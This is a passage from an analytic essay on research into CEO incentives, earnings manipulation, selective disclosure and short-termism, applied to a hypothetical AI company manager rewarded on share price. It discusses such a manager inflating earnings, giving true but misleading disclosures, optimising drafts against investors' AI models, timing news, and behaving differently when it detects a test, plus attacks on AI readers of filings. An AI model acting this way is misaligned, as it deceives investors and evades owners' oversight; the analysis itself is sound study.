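A larger body of research looks at company records. In *CEO incentives and earnings management*, Bergstresser and Philippon (2006) studied American companies from 1994 to 2000. They measured manipulation by accruals, the part of reported profit that does not come from cash received in the year, such as sales that customers have not yet paid for. Accruals involve judgement, so managers can use them to move profit between years. To measure incentives, they divided what a chief executive would gain from a 1% rise in the share price by that gain plus salary and bonus.

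At companies with assets under $1 billion, accruals were larger by about 2% of assets when this ratio was at the 75th percentile (35%) rather than the 25th (8%), after controlling for size, age, industry and other differences. Accruals averaged about 9% of assets. At larger companies, the same difference in the ratio was associated with accruals that were larger by only about 0.4% of assets. Chief executives also exercised unusually large numbers of share options in years of high accruals. Xerox later had to reduce its reported revenue for 1997 to 2001 by $2.1 billion, and its chief executive exercised options worth over $20 million in that period, almost three times as much as in the previous five years.

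Fast-growing companies tend to pay in shares and to have large accruals, and Bergstresser and Philippon could not completely rule out that this explains their result. Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting*, found that chief executives whose options were more sensitive to the share price were more likely to misreport, but found no such effect for shares, restricted stock or bonuses.

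*Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker, 2010) found no positive link between chief executives' equity incentives and accounting irregularities. Most earlier studies started with companies that got into trouble and paired each with a similar one that did not. Armstrong and colleagues instead paired chief executives in similar circumstances who differed in how much their wealth depended on the share price, then counted irregularities: suspicious restatements (corrections of published accounts), shareholder lawsuits and enforcement actions by the SEC. In 4,559 pairs from 2001 to 2005, the executives with more equity had slightly fewer irregularities, if anything. Eight of ten earlier studies had found a positive link, but their findings differed on which kind of equity was responsible, even when their samples overlapped.

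### Why the studies disagree

Nobody can observe manipulation directly. Accruals include a lot of honest judgement. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed point out in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026) that most restatements correct errors rather than fraud. Enforcement actions cover only people who got caught, and good auditors may stop manipulation before it starts. Jayaraman and Milbourn found in *CEO equity incentives and financial misreporting* that the link between equity pay and misreporting appeared only at companies whose auditors had little expertise in the industry.

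The kind of equity an executive holds also matters. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose a share trades at 100 and false accounts would raise it to 110, but there is a 20% chance of discovery, which would send it down to 62. That 38% fall is the average loss after SEC enforcement actions, according to research cited in *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues, 2013). An executive who owns shares gains 10 or loses 38 on each, an average gain of 0.4. Most people would refuse that gamble if their savings depended on it. An executive with an option to buy at 100 that is about to expire gains 10 or nothing, an average of 8, and has much more reason to accept.

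Armstrong and colleagues tested this in the 2013 study by separating how much executives gain when the share price rises from how much they gain when the share becomes riskier. Sensitivity to the price predicted misreporting in ordinary regressions but not in matched pairs. Sensitivity to risk predicted it with both methods, and once they included it, sensitivity to the price added nothing. Executives with many options usually score high on both, which explains much of the earlier disagreement, but not all of it. *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?* (2007) links misstatements to very large holdings of options that are already profitable to exercise, whereas *CEOs on the Edge* (Zhang, Bartol and colleagues, 2008) links manipulation to options that are not yet profitable and to owning few shares.

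None of these studies is a clean test of Stein's model. The model is about how much weight managers put on today's price, and a chief executive who owns many shares but must hold them for ten years puts little weight on it. Studies of when executives become free to sell are closer to a test. The model's managers also inflate earnings through real business decisions that break no rules and so would never lead to a restatement or a lawsuit. The survey is still the best evidence for that behaviour.

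### How common fraud is

Jared Harris and Philip Bromiley put the chance that a company misrepresents its finances at 9% over five years, according to INFORMS, the society that published their study. Only about one in ten of the restatements they examined involved fraud or other illegal practices. Such counts exclude undetected fraud, which Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under much closer scrutiny, and old frauds surfaced. They concluded from the difference in detection that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any given year.

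Investors do not always see through false accounts. Bardos, Golec and Harding, in *Do Investors See through Mistakes in Reported Earnings?*, studied companies that later had to restate annual results. When these companies first announced earnings above expectations, investors valued the false part of the surprise as highly as the true part. Share prices began to fall several months before the restatement. These investors did worse than those in Stein's model, who correctly allow for the inflation. But companies that restate are likely to have inflated their earnings more than usual, so investors could be right about the average company and still badly wrong about these.

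### What carries over to an AI manager

Stein's trap requires a manager whose reward rises with the share price, decisions that investors cannot see, and investors who forecast from earnings. It does not require greed. All three conditions would hold for an AI manager trained on a listed company's share price.

Training could lead a system into the trap even without any plan to deceive. Suppose investors trust the system at first, as in the top row of the first table. Slightly higher inflation brings a slightly higher reward, so training reinforces it until inflation reaches 5. Investors gradually learn to deduct 5, and the system's score ends up 12.5 lower than when it started, even though inflating a little more was better at every step than inflating a little less. A developer who noticed the falling reward might easily blame a bad year in the market.

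A human executive's career can be a reason to inflate earnings and also a reason not to. More than three quarters of the executives in Graham and colleagues' survey said that concern for a manager's reputation helps explain why companies want to hit earnings targets, while only 40% said the same of employees' bonuses. One executive said they would lose their job if they missed the target. An AI manager without a career lacks this reason to inflate earnings, unless its owner replaces systems whenever the price lags. It also lacks the fear of disgrace and prison, which presumably keeps some people from committing the worst frauds.

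The loss of risk aversion points more clearly to greater risk-taking, as it did with the creditors' money. A system trained to maximise its average reward would accept the gamble on false accounts that wins 10 or loses 38, because it gains 0.4 on average. An owner therefore can't assume that plain share-price rewards are as harmless for an AI manager as the matched-pair studies suggest they are for people. This inference is indirect, because those studies covered only people, and it is weaker still for a language model that is given the goal only in its prompt.

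Manipulation may also be easier for an AI manager. A chief financial officer told Graham and colleagues that managing earnings through real decisions is harder than managing them through the accounts, because it requires knowing the operations at every level of the organisation. An AI manager that sets every budget would already have that knowledge, and it would not need accomplices who might expose it. In the simplified model, this means a lower $k$, and halving $k$ doubled the loss.

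Honesty training works against this. Developers can train a system to avoid misleading people, so that inflating earnings costs it something apart from the damage to the company. Adding a cost of $(h/2)b^2$ changes the manager's choice to

$$b = \frac{w\,a}{(1-w)\,k + h}$$

With $h = 2$ and the other numbers as before, inflation falls from 5 to 1 and the loss to the company falls from 12.5 to 0.5. The manager's aversion to misleading investors still applies when the owner puts all the weight on today's price, so inflation settles at 2.5 instead of growing without limit. A strong and stable aversion could therefore, in principle, make an AI manager safer than a human one.

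One difficulty is that training on the share price rewards the system for overcoming that aversion, which could weaken it. Another is that the managers in Stein's model never have to say anything false. A company that spends less on its clients reports its lower costs truthfully, and most of the executives Graham and colleagues interviewed thought that every company would or should do such things, within limits. Language models also learn from business writing, some of which presumably treats hitting the quarter's target as ordinary good management. A system trained never to lie might refuse to falsify the accounts but cut the maintenance budget instead. Human executives surveyed in 2003 answered similarly, with 80% willing to cut spending and 8% willing to change accounting assumptions.

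An AI manager offers one solution that executives don't. Analysts have no reason to believe a company that says it chose not to inflate its earnings, but an owner could let them run a copy of the AI manager through a simulated bad quarter and see what it cuts. If they found that it cut nothing worth keeping, they could stop marking down the company's reported earnings for suspected inflation. The test would be of little use if the system could tell it was a test.

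## Influencing investors through disclosure

An AI manager can also raise the share price by changing what it tells investors, without altering the accounts or the maintenance budget. Companies communicate with investors through annual and quarterly reports, press releases, forecasts and earnings calls, where executives present the latest results and take analysts' questions. The manager chooses which facts to emphasise, what tone to take, when to publish, what to forecast and what to leave out.

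Some efforts to influence investors benefit shareholders. If a company's shares are underpriced because investors have misunderstood something, a manager who corrects the misunderstanding makes the price both higher and more accurate. So an owner would not want to forbid an AI manager from trying to raise the price through what it tells investors.

### A true but selective earnings call

Suppose an AI manager, using everything it knows, values its company at 100 a share. The shares trade at 80 because investors think a new product has flopped. In fact the product is selling well, which is worth 30 a share more than they assume. But the largest customer has just given notice that it will leave next year, which will cost 10 a share, and nobody outside the company knows. On the next earnings call the manager reports the product's sales accurately. It then has four options for the subject of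 customers (the prices in the last two rows are guesses):

| What the manager says about customers | Kind of statement | Price after the call |
|---|---|---|
| "Our largest customer is leaving." | Informing | 100 |
| Nothing | Silence | 110 |
| "Last year 97% of our customers renewed." | True but misleading | 112 |
| "We expect to keep all our large customers." | Lie | 115 |

It is better to judge the call on each subject separately than on whether it brings investors closer to the truth overall. Even the lie passes the overall test, because investors were wrong by 20 before the call and only by 15 after it. The sales figures leave investors right about the product. The renewal rate is accurate, but the manager knows it makes investors more confident about the customers when they should be less confident.

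Silence about the customer is harder to judge. The share price of 110 is too high, but no company can tell investors everything, and rivals also see what it discloses. Much depends on how the manager presents the sales figures. Investors have little reason to draw conclusions about customers if the figures are presented as news about one product. But if the manager presents them as a summary of the company's prospects, leaving out the customer makes the summary misleading, even though every sentence in it is true.

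A reward based on the price after the call ranks the four options from least honest to most honest, with the least honest at the top. The price will fall to 100 when the customer leaves, whatever the manager said, so the ranking depends on whether the reward also counts that fall.

### Words that algorithms score as negative

Companies already adjust their wording to suit their readers, including computer programs. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines the annual and quarterly reports that American companies file with the SEC. Machines made 39% of downloads of these reports in 2003 and 78% in 2016, according to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an early version of the study.

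To estimate how many machine readers a company could expect, the researchers counted earlier downloads of its reports by web crawlers and by any internet address that fetched more than 50 companies' reports in a day. Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, hedge funds that trade by algorithm, downloaded the most.

The researchers then needed an event that changed how machines processed reports but not how people read them. Many programs measure a report's tone by counting its negative words. For years, the usual list of these words came from a general dictionary compiled at Harvard, but in 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for finance, and investors adopted it in their programs. If companies write for machines, those with many machine readers should start avoiding the words on the new list after 2011 and keep using the words on the old one.

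After 2011, a company whose machine downloads were one standard deviation higher used fewer words from the finance list, by about 0.1% of all the words in its report, or 50 words in a report of 50,000. Its use of the Harvard list's negative words did not fall, and in one version of the test it rose slightly. Across all companies, "restatement" became 32.5% less frequent after 2011, and "declined" became 20.6% less frequent. The end of the financial crisis could explain much of those two drops, but it does not explain well why companies with many machine downloads used fewer of the finance list's words in particular.

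In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that can judge whole sentences instead of counting words. Cao and colleagues found that after its release, companies whose shareholders were better equipped with AI reduced the share of sentences that BERT scored as negative. Executives at companies with many machine readers also sounded more positive on earnings calls, according to voice-analysis software.

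This is good evidence that companies try to influence algorithms, but it doesn't establish that the share price rose as a result. Some of the rewording may have helped programs interpret the reports more accurately. A program that counts words would score "The concern about a possible delay is unwarranted" as bad news, so rephrasing the sentence prevents an error. The companies also had a published list to work from, but a system trained on price reactions could learn which words to avoid without seeing the list.

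### Optimism with the figures held fixed

The effect of tone on investors is hard to measure because companies with good prospects tend to sound cheerful. Ideally, researchers would replay the same call in a different tone to analysts who had forgotten the original. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, used language models to approximate this experiment.

Matera collected the executives' prepared remarks from 35,203 calls at 5,370 American companies and hid all the numbers in them. Matera trained one model to predict analysts' profit forecasts from the remarks and several hundred financial measures, and another to predict the profits companies went on to earn. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, then rewrote the remarks to sound, for example, more optimistic or more uncertain, with instructions to keep the figures unchanged. Matera fed the new versions to both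 models and recorded how the predictions changed.

For a share priced at $100, more optimism raised analysts' predicted forecast of earnings per share by about 35 cents and predicted actual earnings by about 26 cents. More talk of uncertainty lowered the predicted forecast by only 9 cents but predicted actual earnings by 41 cents. Matera concludes that analysts overreact to optimism and underreact to uncertainty.

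The 26 cents reflects the fact that companies whose executives talk this way have tended to earn more afterwards, so investors are right to believe some of the optimism. But rewording a call can't change what a company earns, so if a manager adds the optimism by rewriting the script, the whole 35 cents is a mistake. The figures for uncertainty are more encouraging, since an honest warning about risk apparently lowers a company's share price less than it should.

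These are a model's predictions, and no analyst read the rewritten calls. Some of the rewriting also changed the facts, so part of the 35 cents may be the effect of lying. In one of Matera's examples, "in line with our expectations" became "excellent, surpassing expectations", which is false if the original was true. The paper also gives 26 cents as the earnings effect of more confident wording, so one of the two figures may be a misprint. The effect of wording is also small compared with that of the financial measures. Adding the text of the calls to those measures raised the share of variation in one-year forecasts that the model could explain from 68.5% to 69.4%.

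Matera suggests that managers could use the method to test different framings of a message before the call, which an AI manager could do with very little effort. Suppose the effects of truthful drafts of the same call on the share price have a standard deviation of 0.1%. A system that predicted these effects perfectly and chose the best of 1,000 drafts would gain about 0.32% over an average draft, or 32 million at a company worth 10 billion. With a correlation of only 0.3 between predicted and actual effects, it would still gain about 10 million. The system could choose the best-scoring draft without distinguishing whether it is the clearest or the one that makes the risks hardest to notice.

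### Timing, guidance and silence

A manager can also influence investors by choosing when to release news, without changing its wording. Executives often receive shares that they may not sell until a set date, when the shares vest. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) found that chief executives release 20% more discretionary news, which they are free to publish or hold back, in months when their shares vest and they are likely to sell. Only positive news increased. The price rose temporarily, and the chief executives sold soon afterwards.

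Companies released more good news in the months when executives' shares vested. This was probably not a coincidence, because boards had set the vesting dates several years earlier. Companies also released less news in the month before and the month after, which suggests that executives were moving announcements into the vesting month. An AI manager has no shares to sell, but if its reward depends on the share price on a fixed date, it has the same reason to publish good news just before that date and hold bad news until later.

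A manager can create a good surprise without improving earnings by issuing low guidance (the company's forecast of its own results). Suppose analysts correctly expect a company to earn 1.00 a share. If the manager persuades them to expect 0.95, the price slips, then recovers when the company reports 1.00. Shareholders have gained nothing over the whole period. But a developer who bases the reward only on the price reaction to results, to avoid months of noise, would reward the manager for correcting an error it had caused.

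Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can hide bad news by staying silent, as in the table, when investors aren't sure that the manager has any news. If investors were sure, they could treat silence as a sign of bad news, because companies with loyal customers would always say so. Suppose investors think that one in ten silent companies is hiding the loss of a customer worth 10 a share. They deduct only 1, and the price is 109 instead of 110. An AI manager that reads every contract and email would almost certainly know about such a loss. Investors who knew this could treat its silence as bad news and deduct much more, which would give it a reason to disclose its news.

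Investors' use of AI may have the opposite effect. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* reports that companies whose investors rely more on AI cut back their voluntary disclosures after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The paper's explanation is that AI tools sometimes invent facts, so investors who know this trust all disclosures a little less. Companies then gain less from publishing good news, and their silence stands out less. The tools processed information faster, but the paper found no overall improvement in the quality of the information.

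A manager can also disclose information unclearly, hoping that few people take it in. Bok Baik, Alex Kim and colleagues found that markets react less to an earnings call when listeners struggle to understand the speaker, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. They argue that managers may vary the quality of their delivery to suit their own interests. An AI manager with a synthetic voice could easily do the same.

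### Talking about AI without investing in it

AI-washing, the practice of exaggerating a company's use of AI, is a clear recent case of talk without substance. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared what 721 American companies outside the technology industry said about AI on earnings calls from 2016 to 2024 with the share of their employees who worked on AI. Talking about AI did not predict hiring for it over the following two years. Yet the talk was associated with higher returns around the earnings announcement, while the hiring was not.

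Over the next 180 trading days, the shares of companies that had talked without hiring did worse. Funds that specialise in AI companies also gave less weight to such talk. So some investors recognise the exaggeration, but slowly enough for a manager to profit from it first. Executives whose wealth depended more on the share price were more likely to talk more without hiring more.

Hiring is an imperfect measure of AI investment, since a company can also invest by buying software. Research on written disclosures is more favourable to companies. Mirova, an asset manager, summarises a study in which companies with more AI-skilled employees were more likely to mention AI, and those that mentioned it spent more on research the following year. The findings may differ partly because executives can speak more freely on a call than in a regulatory filing.

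*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) argues that sophisticated companies exploit this difference by writing cautiously in annual reports and exaggerating in videos and on social media. The number of Chinese listed companies mentioning AI in quarterly communications grew by more than 380% between 2022 and 2025. Wen and Guo matched regulators' findings of AI-related disclosure violations to 1,247 of their 88,412 company-quarters, or 1.4%. That is probably a small part of the exaggeration, because regulators act only on cases they can prove.

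### Whether AI writers mislead

*More Than Human* used language models to detect AI-generated text in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. It found that managers with stronger incentives to distort the market's view relied on such text less, though one would expect them to use it more if it made misleading investors easier. AI-generated language was more positive and more sophisticated, but it did not appear to help managers mislead anyone.

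The AI-generated language even seemed to help investors. Calls with more of it were associated with smaller errors in analysts' forecasts and a narrower gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell the shares. The benefits were larger where the chief executive was normally unclear or inconsistent in tone. Further statistical tests suggested that the AI-generated language caused the improvement.

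ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so few managers had a capable AI writer for most of that period, and some of the text that the detector flagged in the early years may have been polished human prose. Other research is less favourable. *When AI writes risk*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, describes a study of more than five million sentences from the risk sections of American company reports. AI-generated sentences became 38% more common after ChatGPT's launch, and the more a company used AI to draft these sections, the less investors seemed to learn from them.

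Both findings could be right. An AI writer may help a rambling executive explain the quarter's results and still turn a specific warning into generalities. Consistent with this, *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* found that AI-like text became more common in executives' prepared remarks after early 2023, though not in their answers to questions, and that it expressed less uncertainty than other text.

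*More Than Human* is still the best evidence that AI-written disclosure need not be deceptive. Its findings apply well to a company that asks a general-purpose model to tidy up a script, but less well to an AI manager trained on the share price. In the calls it covers, a person decided what to say, and the model had no stake in how investors reacted. Executives with something to hide could leave the model out, perhaps because they wanted to choose every word themselves. An AI manager writes the disclosure itself and has an incentive to raise the share price.

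Training on the share price would reinforce any way of communicating that raised it, not only clear explanations of the business. Honesty training might still keep the system from telling the lie in the table, but it would be less likely to prevent the statement about the renewal rate, which is true and looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know about the customer.

Share prices are so noisy that a system would be slow to learn from its own announcements which phrases raise the price, but it could also learn from the earnings calls of thousands of other companies.

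### When investors read through AI

Investors increasingly rely on a language model's summary of a report, so the manager has to influence that summary as well as persuade the investor. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down information executives would rather not highlight.

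In a class taught by Bradford Levy at the University of Chicago, students try to get a more favourable reading of an annual report from a language model. They may move sections around but not rewrite anything. This can be enough, because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias, so investors have ways to defend themselves. A rule that only requires each statement to be true would not prevent this kind of manipulation, since both versions of the report contain the same statements.

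Even an annual report's file format can matter. USTP's *Study*, from an Austrian university of applied sciences, reports that companies publishing their annual reports as web pages appear three times as often in ChatGPT's answers as those publishing PDFs, and that the answers are more accurate. An agency that helped run the study works on online reporting, so it has an interest in the result. A company that switches to web pages for this reason makes itself easier to understand, which is hard to object to.

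False text is a more serious problem. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that subtly false news changed an AI trading agent's decisions in about 27% of cases in a simulation of Bitcoin trading. Showing the agent evidence from past prices made it more robust. An agent that analyses companies might be harder to fool because it can check a story against earnings and accounts, which Bitcoin doesn't have, but much of that information comes from the company itself.

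Before publishing a disclosure, an AI manager could test each draft on the same models that investors use, which human executives have never been able to do. If many investors rely on similar models, wording that works on one model will probably work on the others.

Executives may also respond differently when they think a machine is asking. Lin (2025), in *Corporate Communication with AI-Equipped Investors*, registered an experiment to test this on about 2,700 online earnings conferences in China. Each company receives the same four questions, but companies are randomly assigned to receive them from what appears to be a person or an AI system. The experiment measures whether managers reply, how neutral their replies are and how the share price changes.

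### What American law forbids

Fear of lawsuits seems to restrain companies. Cao and colleagues found that companies with less to fear from litigation did more to manage the tone that machines read. The main American rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the speaker's other statements misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

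The loss of the largest customer is almost certainly material, so quoting the renewal rate without mentioning the loss could lead to a lawsuit. Saying nothing about customers is safer. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. But the SEC requires companies to discuss known trends in their quarterly and annual reports, and can act against companies that omit them.

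The lie has a possible legal defence because it is a forecast. A 1995 law protects companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. Courts are sceptical of warnings that something might happen when it already has, so the defence would probably fail here. The defence works better for vaguer optimistic statements, and an AI manager could learn to attach the right warnings.

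Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, requires a company that gives material non-public information to analysts or selected shareholders to give it to everybody, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was not. A call that anyone can listen to complies with this rule, however much it leaves out. An AI manager risks breaking the rule when it talks to hundreds of investors privately. The SEC wrote the rule with human officials in mind, but the duty falls on the company, so using software for these conversations probably wouldn't avoid it. An AI manager could still give each investor a different selection of facts that are already public. For example, it might tell a cautious fund about long contracts and an adventurous one about growth.

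Proving intent is likely to be the hardest part of a case against a company with an AI manager. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must show that the defendant meant to deceive them, or was at least severely reckless. Their complaint must give facts that make such intent or recklessness at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. The company can't avoid responsibility for a statement by blaming the software, because the Supreme Court treats whoever has ultimate authority over a statement as its maker. But a company has no mind of its own, so courts usually look for an officer or employee who knew the truth.

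In the example there may be no such person, because the customer's notice went into the AI manager's records and the directors approved the script without knowing about it. American courts have no settled rule on whether information in an AI system counts as something the company knew. Investors would probably argue instead that the directors were reckless, because they rewarded a system for moving the share price and then approved its script without checking what was left out. That argument would be easier to make if somebody had warned the directors. The less directors read, the harder it is to prove that they knew about an omission, which weakens their incentive to supervise.

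An AI system's records could help investors in court. If the system wrote 1,000 drafts and rejected one that mentioned the customer, the court could see what it had passed over. But the records might contain only a predicted price for each draft, with no sign that any person or AI system had considered whether the chosen draft was misleading. If training had already taught the system to avoid such subjects, it might never have written the honest draft.

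Intent matters less when a company is selling securities. The SEC can then act against misleading statements made through negligence, and investors who buy shares under a false registration statement, the document that describes a new issue, can recover from the company without proving fault. An ordinary earnings call usually falls outside both rules if the company isn't selling securities.

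## The period over which the price is rewarded

An owner who rewards an AI manager for the share price has to choose a horizon, the period over which to measure the price change. Armour and Eidenmueller listed this among the choices a programmer can't avoid. The horizon matters because share prices contain errors and leave out what investors can't see. A longer horizon gives investors time to learn what they missed before the owner settles the reward. If prices were always right, the horizon would hardly matter. A decision that will cost the company 15 in three years would lower the price by nearly 15 the day the manager made it, so even a reward paid the next day would reflect the damage.

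### Publicity or investment

Suppose an AI manager can take one of two actions. A publicity campaign based on promises the company can't keep raises the share price by 10 in year 1 and lowers it by 15 in year 3. An investment lowers the price by 4 in year 1, because investors see the cost but not the benefit, and raises it by 16 in year 5. The table gives the total effect on the price at the end of each year.

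| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | +10 | +10 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Investment | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | +12 |

The manager's best choice depends on when the price is measured for the reward. It is publicity if the price is measured after one year, neither action after three or four years, and the investment after five years.

A developer could instead reward each year's price change and add up the rewards with a discount factor $\gamma$. Publicity then earns $10 - 15\gamma^2$ and the investment earns $-4 + 16\gamma^4$. The two are equal when $\gamma$ is about 0.76. Publicity earns more when $\gamma$ is 0.5 (6.25 against −3), and the investment earns more when $\gamma$ is 0.9 (6.5 against −2.15).

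Even a careful developer could choose a discount factor equivalent to 0.76 a year or less without realising it, because the factor applies once per period and a period can be short. Developers often set it to 0.99. If the reward is each month's price change, that comes to about 0.89 a year, and the manager invests. If the reward is each trading day's price change, it comes to about 0.08 a year, and the manager runs the campaign. The manager would favour the investment only if the daily factor were above about 0.9989.

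Any factor below 1 also rewards the manager for raising the price temporarily. At 0.9 a year, a rise of 10 that reverses two years later still gives a net reward of 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. With a factor of exactly 1, the rise and the fall cancel out, and the total reward is the final price minus the starting price. But the manager can still gain from a temporary rise if it lasts past the final date. A manager whose reward depends on the price at the end of year 5 would reject the campaign in year 1 and run it in year 4, because the price wouldn't fall until year 6.

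### Holding periods

Boards lengthen a human executive's horizon by delaying when the executive may sell shares. Most awards take three to five years to vest in full, often in instalments. Some companies add a holding period, during which the executive must keep the vested shares. The UK's corporate governance code recommends at least five years for vesting and holding combined.

Instalments weaken the effect more than one might expect. Suppose a chief executive receives five shares, one of which vests at the end of each year, and sells each as soon as possible. The executive gains 10 + 10 − 5 − 5 − 5 = 5 from publicity but loses 4 from the investment, because four of the five sales come too early to benefit from it. Publicity therefore pays the executive more, even though the award takes five years to vest fully. If the executive must hold each share for two more years, the sales happen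 in years 3 to 7, and the executive loses 25 from publicity and gains 28 from the investment.

An owner could copy this design for an AI manager by rewarding the average price in years 3 to 7. There is some evidence that longer horizons work for human executives. Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal (2016) studied shareholder votes on proposals to make executive pay more long-term. They compared companies where a proposal narrowly passed with companies where one narrowly failed, because the result of such a close vote is close to chance. Passing a proposal improved long-run performance.

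### What executives do when their shares vest

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) examines the value of the shares and options that vested in each quarter. Boards set vesting dates years ahead, so that value is unlikely to reflect the company's current prospects. Comparing executives who sell shares with those who don't would prove little, because an executive who privately expects trouble may sell shares and cut investment for that reason.

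When it was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more of their shares that quarter, or 16% of the average. Growth in research and capital spending fell by an annualised 0.2% of the company's assets ($20 million at a company with assets of $10 billion), or 11% of the average investment rate. In the same quarters, companies were more likely to issue positive guidance, and analysts raised their earnings forecasts. Chief executives concentrated their sales shortly after the guidance.

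The study measures how much companies invested, so it can't establish that the cancelled investments were good. Chief executives may normally overspend and stop when a sale approaches, but an executive on an efficiency drive would probably cut other waste too, and operating costs did not change relative to sales. The link between vesting and lower investment was also generally weaker at companies with large shareholders, who have reason to look past this quarter's earnings. Boards might instead schedule vesting for quarters in which they expect few good opportunities, but the result held when Edmans and colleagues counted only awards at least two years old, so boards would have had to predict those quarters at least two years ahead.

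A follow-up, *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019), found that companies bought back more shares and announced more acquisitions when more of the chief executive's equity vested, and that their shares did worse over the following years.

*Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (Ladika and Sautner, 2020) studies an event that abruptly shortened executives' horizons. An American accounting rule, FAS 123-R, was about to make companies treat unvested options as an expense. Hundreds of companies avoided the charge by letting the options vest early, so their executives could cash in ahead of schedule. The rule took effect for each company at the start of its financial year, so the order in which companies came under it was almost random. After the options vested, chief executives cut investment, reported higher earnings and then sold more shares. Companies chose whether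 to speed up vesting, but they did so to protect reported income, which makes poor investment prospects a less likely explanation for the cuts.

### What earnings targets cost

Executives who plan to sell want good earnings now, and "good" means meeting analysts' forecasts. In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, Terry (2023) compared American companies that just met the forecast with companies that just missed it. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at those that just met it, and their growth in new patents over the next four years was 23 percentage points lower. Their top executives earned 3.6% more and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave within a year, when the average rate of leaving was 12.3%. Terry interprets these gaps as signs that companies cut research to meet the forecast, not as effects of meeting it.

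In Terry's model, boards deliberately create short-term pressure by penalising missed targets, because managers enjoy running large research programmes and would otherwise spend too much on them. This raises the value of a typical company by about 1%. But research also benefits other companies and customers, so cutting it lowers annual economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points and leaves people worse off by the equivalent of about 1% of their consumption. Short-term pressure in this model therefore benefits shareholders at the expense of society as a whole, much like DuPont's pollution.

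Short-term pressure benefits shareholders only if it corrects a manager's tendency to spend on research for its own sake. An AI manager has no obvious reason to want a large laboratory, although training on business writing could conceivably give it a preference for growth. If it has no such preference, the pressure harms shareholders too.

### Shareholders who plan to sell

Current shareholders may also have a less respectable reason to want a short horizon, which is that they hope to sell their shares for more than they are worth. *Executive Compensation and Short-Termist Behaviour in Speculative Markets* (Patrick Bolton, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong, 2006) models a market in which investors disagree about a company's value and pessimists can't easily bet against it, so the optimists set the price. In that market, a shareholder owns both a claim on the company's profits and the chance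 to sell to somebody who overrates them.

Suppose everybody thinks a company is worth 100, but next year's news will divide investors into a group who value it at 130 and a group who value it at 70. The price will then be about 130. If the manager takes on a fashionable project that lowers the average estimate to 95 but widens the two groups' valuations to 145 and 45, next year's price will be about 145. Shareholders who sell at that price gain 15 from a project that destroys 5 of value, and the buyers bear the loss.

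Shareholders who want to sell in a year would tie the manager's pay to next year's price, knowing how the manager will respond. Requiring the manager to hold shares for a long period would work against them. Boards can't easily rewrite a human executive's contract a year before shareholders want to sell, but an owner can change the time horizon in an AI manager's prompt at any time.

### The case against worrying

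In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), Steven Kaplan questioned the complaint, made since about 1980, that American companies neglect long-term investment. If the critics had been right, decades of neglected investment should have reduced profits by then, but profits were close to record highs as a share of the economy. Venture capital funds should also have earned exceptional returns by financing the projects that listed companies turned down, but funds raised since the late 1990s mostly hadn't.

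Mark Roe reached a similar conclusion in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2018). The Cato Institute (2026) quotes Roe's verdict that the theory's economy-wide predictions are "largely undemonstrated, implausible, or untrue". The institute adds that American research spending has grown a great deal since modern quarterly reporting began in 1970, but concedes that this comparison is too simple.

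Kaplan and Roe could be right about the economy even if the vesting studies are right about executives. A loss of 0.05 percentage points of growth a year adds up to about 2% of output over forty years, which nobody would notice in Kaplan's profit figures. Their evidence also comes from executives with mixed incentives, most of whom hold shares for years and care about their reputations. That is little reason to be reassured about a system whose entire reward arrives after one quarter.

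The dispute over how often companies should report their results revived in 2026. In May, the SEC proposed a rule, *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), that would let listed American companies report every six months instead of every three. FCLTGlobal, a nonprofit that promotes long-term investment, supports the change as a way to reduce short-termism. The proposal met more public opposition than any previous federal rule proposal, according to Zach's *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent, but investors have doubts* (2026). In late November, before the rule was final, four accounting professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

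Britain stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014, and fewer than 10% of companies gave them up, according to Jones Day's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). Fried (2026), in *Should Directors Control Reporting Frequency?*, cites research which found that those companies lost analyst coverage and did not detectably increase investment. Fried also points out that missing a half-yearly target could matter more than missing a quarterly one, in which case managers might sacrifice even more to hit it.

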